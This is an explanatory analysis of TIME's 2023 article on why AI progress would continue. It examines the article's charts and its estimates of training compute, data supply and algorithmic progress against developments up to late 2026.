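# TIME's 2023 article "4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down"

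## What the TIME article said in August 2023

*4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* is an explanatory article by the journalist Will Henshall that TIME magazine published on 2 August 2023. Henshall argued that three measurable inputs drive progress in artificial intelligence (AI): computing power, data and algorithms. All three had grown or improved for decades, and he expected this to continue, which would keep AI systems improving quickly for at least some years. Most of the figures came from Epoch, now Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI systems and studies where the field is heading.

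The article appeared a week after a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on regulating AI. One witness was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that "the single most important thing to understand about AI" was its speed. Henshall set out to explain that speed. If Henshall was right, forecasters can predict AI progress well enough from the growth of its inputs, without foreseeing any particular discovery. That would make AI an exception to the common view of scientific progress as a matter of unpredictable, sudden insights that make sense only afterwards.

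### Compute, data and algorithms

A modern AI system is usually an artificial neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. Developers train it by running a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the program does well on a large set of examples. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication). Because it is a total and not a speed, a slow computer running for months can perform as many operations as a fast one running for days.

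According to Henshall, more compute lets a system process more examples and represent the relationships among them in finer detail. Processing more examples also involves the second input, data. A *data point* is one training example, such as an image for a system that recognises pictures or a token (a word or a piece of one) for a language model. Henshall used the phrase "home run" as an illustration. A language model that has processed more text has processed more sentences in which "run" follows "home", so it has a better basis for predicting when "run" will come next.

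*Algorithmic progress* means improvement in methods, which lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute or data. It is harder to measure than the other two inputs because researchers can't count methods the way they count operations or words. Instead, they estimate how much compute a better method saves.

Researchers usually express such trends as doubling times. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. Epoch had estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, which means it grew by a factor of four each year. For the contribution of algorithms, Henshall took from Epoch a doubling time of nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, corresponds to a factor of only 1.4 each year. Over five years, these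 rates multiply a quantity by roughly 1,000, 100 and 6, respectively.

Gains from compute and algorithms also multiply. If a developer uses four times as much compute as a year earlier, and better methods make each operation 2.5 times as effective, the result is equivalent to using ten times the compute with the old methods. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year.

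### The four charts

Three of the charts correspond to the three inputs. The first shows the training compute of AI systems over time, and Henshall illustrates its range with two systems. The Perceptron Mark I, an early neural network from 1957, learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. Training it took around 700,000 operations. Training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10^25). That is about 3 × 10^19 times as many, or about 65 doublings in 66 years.

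Compute grew faster after about 2010 than the average of one doubling a year suggests. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, told Henshall that researchers before then concentrated on inventing new techniques, while compute grew mainly because chips were getting cheaper. Then they found that larger models kept justifying the extra cost, and developers began to spend heavily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. At one doubling every six months, the 13 years from 2010 to 2023 would account for 26 of the 65 doublings. The other 39 would fall in the preceding 53 years, at about one every 16 months. The article's forecast concerns the faster trend, which had lasted little more than a decade and depended on rising budgets.

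The second chart shows the number of data points used in training. Henshall compared the six data points of the original Perceptron paper with the number used for Meta's language model LLaMA, which Henshall put at around one billion.

The third chart, on algorithms, shows how much compute and data developers needed to reach 80.9% accuracy on an image-recognition test. Holding accuracy fixed is a sensible way to isolate the effect of methods, because greater computing power cannot explain why a later system reaches the same accuracy with fewer operations. But the chart covers only image recognition, and readers in 2023 were mostly interested in language models. The rate of improvement it shows applies to language models only if methods in the two fields improve at a similar pace.

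The fourth chart concerns results. It compares the scores of AI systems on standard tests, known as benchmarks, with human scores, using data from Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 blog post by a company that builds language-model products for businesses. Benchmarks have different scoring systems, so Contextual AI put them on a common scale:

scaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

Here X is the AI system's score, H is the human score, and S is the best score that the test's creators reported when they introduced it. The scaled score for every test starts at −1 and reaches human level at 0. If S is 60 and H is 90, a system that scores 75 has a scaled score of −0.5, halfway to human level. The tests include Switchboard, which measures speech recognition on recorded conversations, and SQuAD 2.0, which measures reading comprehension. Our World in Data explains that some SQuAD 2.0 questions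 have no answer, and the system has to recognise this.

Several of the curves climb steeply and then level off. Much of the levelling is weak evidence of slowing progress, because a system close to a test's maximum score has little room to improve. Contextual AI noted that systems mastered GLUE, a test of language understanding, within a year of its introduction, and mastered its harder replacement even faster. The time systems take to master a test after its introduction is therefore more informative than the slope near the top. The chart is weak support for Henshall's opening statement that AI recognises images and speech better than humans do, because it shows this only for particular collections of images and recordings. Contextual AI began its own post by complaining that the ability to measure AI "has never been worse".

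### The argument and its predictions

Put as premises, Henshall's argument runs as follows:

1. Growth in compute, data and algorithms drives the capabilities of AI systems, and does so predictably.
2. Each of the three has grown for decades.
3. Each will keep growing for some years.
4. Therefore progress will continue "at breakneck speed for at least the next few years".

Premise 2 is a matter of record and the least controversial premise. The charts alone do not fully support Premise 1. They show inputs and test scores rising over the same period, but not how much capability a given increase in compute produces. Henshall also did not define "breakneck speed", so almost any visible improvement would satisfy a generous reading of the conclusion.

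In testimony, Amodei made a version of the same argument with different premises. Amodei multiplied together the quantity of chips used in training (growing by a factor of two to five each year), the speed of the chips (doubling every one to two years) and the effectiveness of algorithms (roughly doubling every year). The product grows by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year. Amodei thought these factors "not likely to slow down anytime soon", which is close to Henshall's wording. The first two factors are both parts of compute, and the formula omits data, the one input for which Henshall reported an approaching limit.

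The article's more specific forecasts are easier to check than its conclusion:

| Prediction | Who made it | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps growing at its current rate | Sevilla | "For a while" |
| Growth in compute then slows to the pace at which computing gets cheaper | Sevilla | When further spending stops being worthwhile |
| Developers run out of high-quality text | Epoch | By 2026 |
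| The shortage of text does not prevent further improvement | Sevilla | None |
| Better algorithms keep adding to the effect of compute and data | Sevilla | None |
| AI could give many people access to dangerous scientific know-how | Amodei | Two to three years |

The second prediction is hard to reconcile with the headline. Sevilla, the article's main expert, expected companies to spend more on each system until a large increase in compute brought only a slight improvement. After that, compute would grow only because its price was falling. Based on the doubling times above, its annual growth would fall from a factor of four to about 1.4, a severe slowdown in the input the article discussed most. Henshall therefore forecasts some years of fast growth followed by a slower period starting at an unspecified date, which is a more cautious forecast than the headline suggests.

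Data was the nearer problem. The amount of text used in training had been growing faster than people were adding new text to the internet, which is why Epoch expected a shortage by 2026. Henshall contrasted this with a quotation from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, who had said on a podcast that "the data situation is still quite good" and that there was "still lots to go". In the transcript published by the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever's next sentence is "But at some point the data will run out." Moments earlier, he had said that developers would need ways to improve their models without more data by the time that happened. Sutskever and Epoch therefore disagreed less than the quotation suggests, since both expected a shortage, though Sutskever did not treat it as imminent. On another podcast, Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would interrupt progress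 at perhaps 10%.

Sevilla was confident because data had never held AI back before, so researchers had mostly worked on saving compute and had probably not yet found simple ways to save data or use low-quality text. This is plausible, and it makes the argument somewhat more resilient, since one input can partly make up for another. But it is also a guess about inventions that nobody had yet made, and Henshall's approach was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

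The last prediction in the table, unlike the others, is a warning about consequences. Henshall reported Amodei as saying that within two to three years a wide range of people might use AI to gain know-how "that even experts today do not have". In his testimony, Amodei made two separate claims. One was that AI might produce "extraordinary insights" across many sciences in that period. The other was about biological weapons, a risk Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity specialists. He said that some steps in making such weapons require knowledge that can't be found in textbooks or on Google, and that the AI systems of 2023 could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing steps by mid-2025 to mid-2026, unless developers put safeguards in place. That is a lower bar than the one in Henshall's paraphrase,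 because some specialists already have this knowledge. The forecast is also conditional, so it would be hard to test if safeguards succeeded.

Henshall presented the warning as something Amodei said at the hearing, but the quoted phrases, including the one about people who can "wreak havoc", come from Amodei's written testimony. He also gave the warning about biology in his spoken opening statement, but without those phrases (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

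### Sources and background

Sevilla was the only researcher Henshall interviewed for the article. He directs the organisation that produced most of the estimates, so he could clarify them but not check them independently. For the other two people cited on the future of AI, Sutskever and Amodei, the article used remarks made on podcasts and in the Senate. Both men knew what their laboratories were doing and had access to unpublished results, but they also worked for companies that had raised billions of dollars on the expectation that larger training runs would pay off.

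Henshall also wrote that "most people working in AI" did not expect progress to slow soon, but cited no survey. The hearing offers some indirect support for this claim. Two academic witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also described progress as fast, and in Hendrix's transcript Bengio says that many leading researchers had come to think human-level AI might be only years or a few decades away. This is still the opinion of a few prominent people, so the case for the article has to rest more on Epoch's measurements, which other researchers can inspect, than on any consensus.

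Epoch had published its main studies of training compute, algorithmic progress and the supply of data in 2022. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022, according to its page *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022). Good Ventures, in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), dates a further Open Philanthropy grant of $6,922,565 to April 2023. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI said in its *2023 Impact Report* (2023) that it had enough to cover its expenses until September 2025, and listed TIME among the outlets that had mentioned its work.

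Henshall was an editorial fellow at TIME who covered technology, mainly AI. In July 2024, Henshall joined Open Philanthropy as a program associate in AI governance and policy, according to Open Philanthropy's staff page *Will Henshall*. The organisation has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and its *Will Henshall* page now lists Henshall as senior program officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects".

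TIME has corrected the article once, on 6 November 2023. It had originally written that GPT-4 was released more than 70 years after the Perceptron Mark I was developed. The correct interval is 66 years. The error does not affect the forecasts.

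## Training compute: the growth rate in 2023 and since

AI developers usually keep their training compute secret, so the chart of training compute consists largely of outside estimates. Epoch AI takes the figures from developers' publications where it can. Otherwise it estimates them from what the developer has disclosed about the model or the hardware.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

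Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two methods. One is to count the operations:

compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

A connection is a link between two artificial neurons, and its strength is one of the network's adjustable numbers. Each connection needs one multiplication and one addition when the network processes an example, which accounts for the 2. Working out how to adjust the connections takes about twice as much computation as processing the example, so training takes about three times as much in total. Training a language model with one billion connections for one pass over 20 billion tokens therefore takes 2 × 10^9 × 3 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

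The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs and illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI had reported using roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip over 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation, the total is

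2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Only the 2,500 chip-days came from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed the utilisation and the number format. The format affects the estimate because chips work faster on less precise numbers. With 50% utilisation, the estimate would be two thirds higher.

The caption of TIME's chart gives a margin of error of a factor of 2, or a factor of 5 for models such as GPT-4 whose developers disclosed little. GPT-4's training compute could therefore be anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI has since adopted wider margins, and now labels its estimates "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30).

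Errors of this size have little effect on a long trend. If compute appears to have grown by a factor of 4 a year for 13 years, and the last estimate is wrong by a factor of 5, the true rate is still between about 3.5 and 4.5. The same errors matter much more over the two or three years since the article appeared.

### Fitting a growth rate

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected training compute estimates for 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Before 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, with an uncertainty range of 4.3 to 9.0 months. This is consistent with the doubling time of about six months that Epoch gave for the period since 2010.

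The 5.7-month doubling time, however, applies only to what the researchers called regular-scale models. They put 16 other systems in a separate large-scale group, which began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Large companies trained these systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as was normal at the time. Compute within this group doubled only every 9.9 months. Henshall left this result out, although GPT-4 resembles the large-scale models far more than the regular ones. Over five years, compute grows about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months, but 67-fold if it doubles every 9.9 months.

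The omission is less serious than it looks from those numbers. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale group by intuition, then found a statistical criterion to match. They said they were not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth might be noise. Among systems that set a new record for compute, they found that compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

Earlier researchers had reached very different rates from smaller samples. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez analysed 15 systems in 2018 and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold growth a year. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled soon after Amodei and Hernandez published. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017, for AlphaGo Zero. At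 the earlier rate, compute would have grown about 450-fold in the two and a half years between those runs.

Much of the contradiction comes from AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute for its time, mostly to simulate games of Go. A trend line looks too steep if it ends with AlphaGo Zero and too flat if it starts there. Epoch AI ran into the same problem in May 2024, when it repeated the 2022 analysis with three times as many estimates. It now defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. Without AlphaGo Zero and a related system, growth in these models' training compute slowed to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. Including the two systems lowered the figure to 3.3.

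Epoch AI also checked whether its trend would have predicted GPT-4's training compute. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, growth of four times a year leads to 10^25 by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. This is close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 2 × 10^25. But the growth rate came partly from data on models released after GPT-3. Using only earlier data, Epoch AI got rates between 3 and 7 times a year, which would have put GPT-4 between about 7 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25.

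| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | Largest systems | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years | Under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
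| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |

The later estimates are closer together than the early ones. Fourfold growth per year was a fair summary in 2023, though it was an average over very different kinds of models.

### Sevilla's two-phase forecast

Sevilla told Henshall he expected compute to grow at first because of both rising spending and cheaper chips, and later because of cheaper chips alone.

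According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, dated 5 November 2026, training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these imply that training compute is growing by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020. The cost figure is uncertain, though. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown by a factor of only 2.4 a year since 2016.

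Without the rise in spending, training compute would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, slightly faster than under Moore's law. Over five years, it would grow by a factor of 7, compared with about 3,000 at the current rate. The article's forecast therefore depends mostly on how long companies keep increasing their spending.

AI companies were still increasing their spending on compute in late 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But companies also need compute to run their models for customers and to run experiments, so higher spending does not necessarily mean larger training runs.

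Training runs kept to the trend until at least mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a database page from October 2024, forecast that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 or 2025 if compute continued to grow fourfold each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above that level. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 24 times the estimate for GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, or growth of 3.9 times a year.

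This matches the article's rate almost exactly, but partly by luck. If the GPT-4 estimate is wrong by a factor of 5, the true rate between the two models could be as low as 2 or as high as 8.

The trend since then is less clear. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. If the record had kept growing 3.9 times a year, it would have reached about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Epoch's page may have been out of date, since the largest data centre it listed had less than half the capacity of the largest on the November dashboard. Developers may also have done larger runs without releasing enough information for outsiders to estimate their size. But the dashboard's fivefold growth is an average since 2020, and a slowdown in the past year or so would barely affect it.

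The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips did grow more slowly after 2023. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, it has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because a developer can use a larger share of the world's chips for a single run or train for longer.

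### When the largest models stopped being the best

Henshall's argument depends on the assumptions that compute for the largest training runs keeps growing and that the models with the most compute are the ones that advance what AI can do. The second assumption became doubtful in 2025.

OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each full generation of GPT. Another increase of that size would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers divide compute between training stages.

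In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Post-training comes afterwards and includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for successful answers or actions. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found that post-training could produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that adding compute to post-training brought large gains. Epoch AI gives an illustrative example in round numbers, in which a developer who spends $2 million on the new kind of post-training can match the performance of a $200 million pretraining run with one that cost $20 million. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate, partly because the saving depends on the benchmark.

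OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more post-training data and more time, and competitors such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding. Epoch AI thought the smaller run was a temporary departure and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total, after which developers could increase it only by making the whole run bigger.

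In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates, and GPT-5 was an extreme case of this. Growth of five times a year would have meant a more than fiftyfold increase. The largest training runs did grow at about that pace, but some, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

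These comparisons cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. A defender of Henshall could reasonably argue that compute was still driving progress, but that the chart leaves out compute used outside the final run.

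In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of its training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

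In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who had put the compute for Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26, halved his estimate of the hardware involved. One of the assumptions he changed was that Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which is typically about twice as fast as 16-bit. Epoch AI also had to assume a number format for ImageGPT. Nesov also noted that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

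This is a more serious problem for a chart built on outside estimates than the margin of error in the caption. Random errors partly cancel out when a researcher fits a line through many models, but errors in the same direction do not, and if overestimates have grown over time, they make the trend too steep. They may have grown because Epoch AI inferred the compute of some secretive models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from their benchmark scores. If developers find ways to get better scores from the same compute, this method produces estimates that are too high. Using these estimates to support Henshall's argument is also circular, because the method relies on the link between compute and capability that the argument is meant to establish.

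The disclosure weakens the case for using the chart as a guide to the best models. It does not refute the trend in the largest runs, since Grok 4 is not an Anthropic model. Nor does it justify reducing the estimates for other companies by the same proportion, because Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家, though it does not have their data. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The lower end now looks more likely, since one of the leading developers is mostly below that threshold.

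### Limits on further growth

Since 2018, developers have enlarged their training runs mainly by using more chips. Epoch AI attributes 40–48% of the growth in training compute to this, and the rest mostly to faster chips and longer runs. Chip utilisation changed little.

The length of a training run is the hardest of these to keep increasing. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, but runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of nearly fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by building larger clusters of chips faster, or by spreading a run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

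Chip supply may become a tighter limit than it is now. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can expand faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share. If their compute grew fivefold each year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double annually and reach 100% within about two years. Epoch AI argues that their growth would then depend on how fast manufacturers increased total production.

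The power that each chip draws is also rising by a few percent a year, so more chips need more electricity. The largest data centres approach a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build. Epoch AI has argued that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will wait to see what each generation of models earns before they pay for the next. Because larger projects also take longer to complete, Epoch expected compute growth to slow soon.

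Epoch AI is more optimistic. According to its dashboard in November 2026, the growth in training compute, costs and power still appeared "set to continue through 2030". If training compute grows fourfold each year from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. In Epoch AI's median scenario from May 2025, the chips and other equipment for the largest run cost $200 billion by 2030, and in its aggressive scenario they cost $1 trillion. In its conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and investment levels off at $30 billion, for instance because AI progress disappoints.

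The conservative scenario, in which spending levels off because more compute is no longer worth the price, is the closest to what Sevilla described to Henshall. In the median scenario, growth slows only after 2030, because power stations and chip factories cannot expand fast enough. Investment then grows by 20% a year. If chips kept improving at their present rate, training compute would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year, less than half the rate in the article.

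## Data and algorithms: the predicted shortage and the nine-month doubling

Henshall expected developers to use up the useful text on the internet, and thought better algorithms might make up for the shortage. That depends on how much text is left, and on whether better algorithms reduce the need for data or only for compute.

### How much text LLaMA used

Henshall's figure of around one billion data points for LLaMA is too low by a factor of at least a thousand. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports training the two smaller models on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The increase over the Perceptron's six data points is therefore up to 230 billion-fold, not the 160 million-fold Henshall reported.

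The mistake understates the growth of data, so correcting it strengthens that part of the argument. But the mistake also makes the shortage look further away than it was. Epoch later estimated that training datasets grow 2.4-fold each year and that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, holds about 130 trillion tokens. At that rate, a dataset of one billion tokens would take more than 13 years to reach the size of Common Crawl, while LLaMA's would take about five.

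LLaMA also relied on web pages more than the article suggested. Henshall wrote that 67% of the data came from Common Crawl, but another 15% came from C4, a filtered dataset made from Common Crawl.

### The forecast and its revision

The 2026 date came from *Will we run out of data?* (2022), in which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the stock of high-quality text with the growth of training datasets. Their 2024 revision covered all public human-written text, and they expected developers to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

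The revised estimate of the stock starts with Google's index, which contains about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed only 10–40% was good enough to use. They multiplied the remainder by three to five, because developers can train on the same text several times, although each repetition helps less. This gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

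The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If they grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, they will be 40 times as large in a little over four years, in 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated demand from training compute. Training takes about 6 operations per connection per token (the 2 × 3 in Epoch AI's formula), and a model makes the best use of a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per connection. If D is the number of tokens and C is training compute, then C = 6 × (D/20) × D, so

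D = √(20C/6)

By this formula, a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4, would need the whole effective stock. Many developers use more data than the formula recommends, as Touvron and colleagues did with LLaMA, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. If all developers used five times as many tokens per connection, the shortage would arrive about a year earlier.

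The date moved mainly because Villalobos and colleagues counted more text as usable. The 2022 forecast concerned high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia articles. In 2023, other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than hand-picked collections, which supports Sevilla's guess that developers would find ways to use lower-quality text. Researchers had also measured how much a developer gains by repeating data.

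Demand grows so quickly that doubling the stock of this kind of text would delay the shortage by less than ten months. Private messages and closed social media platforms might add enough text for another year and a half, but using them would seriously violate privacy. Hiring people to write would add text more slowly. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

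They saw more promise in synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The evidence on the usefulness of synthetic data was mixed. Training models repeatedly on their own output can make that output more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

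### What happened by 2026

Public text does not appear to have run out. OpenAI and Google did not disclose the size of their largest datasets, but the formula above gives a rough estimate. A training run of Grok 4's size, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need about 41 trillion tokens, or a tenth of the effective stock. Even with five times as many tokens per connection, it would need less than a quarter of the stock. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to less than 18 trillion tokens. The original forecast about high-quality text is harder to judge, because better filtering blurred the line between high-quality text and the rest of the web.

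In 2023, Ilya Sutskever did not treat a data shortage as imminent, but he later became more pessimistic. In December 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining in its existing form would end because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet.

OpenAI's measurements help explain why he might have thought so. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Only GPT-4.5, a larger model, did clearly better in that period. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

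Progress in pretraining then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to data on loss, a measure of prediction error. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as evidence against a plateau.

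If a lack of text had been holding pretraining back, progress should have slowed in 2026. But the evidence comes from 13 models and a small set of test data taken entirely from OpenAI's own codebase, so it may not apply to ordinary prose. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubted this. The figures also don't show whether the improvement came from more compute, better data or better methods.

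Reinforcement learning also changed what kind of data developers needed. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said in TIME's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* that good data was especially scarce in reasoning and mathematics. Computers can often check answers in these subjects. A reinforcement-learning environment gives a model tasks and scores its attempts automatically, for example by running tests on the code it writes. Because the model generates the attempts itself, developers need good tasks and reliable scoring more than additional human text. This helped most in the areas where Villalobos and colleagues had expected synthetic data to work, and much less in subjects without a clear way to score answers.

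### Where the nine-month figure came from

Henshall took the nine-month doubling from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They used data on more than a hundred image-recognition models, all tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Leaving out random error, their equation for a model's accuracy was

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the two parts are multiplied together, a model with abundant compute but little data still does badly. Effective compute depends on both the compute used and the year:

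C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

Better algorithms therefore add 0.159 to C each year, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. At that rate, algorithms take 0.107/0.159 of a year, or about eight months, to match a doubling of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data and got an average of 8.95 months, the source of the article's "nine months".

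The 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 3.55 to 25.4 months. At the short end, algorithms make compute about 10 times as effective each year, and at the long end only 1.4 times, no faster than Moore's law. Over five years, the gain could be from 5-fold to more than 100,000-fold. In the text, Henshall mentioned neither this interval nor the restriction to image recognition, and presented the nine-month figure as a general finding about AI. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of progress because they could not tell from their data whether it was speeding up or slowing down, so their estimate is little help in judging whether the trend would last.

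The result also depends on the accuracy level chosen. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, halved only every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and less than a month for 88%. Early methods might need enormous compute to reach a very high score, which makes later methods look far more efficient. TIME's third chart used 80.9%, so a different choice would have changed its slope.

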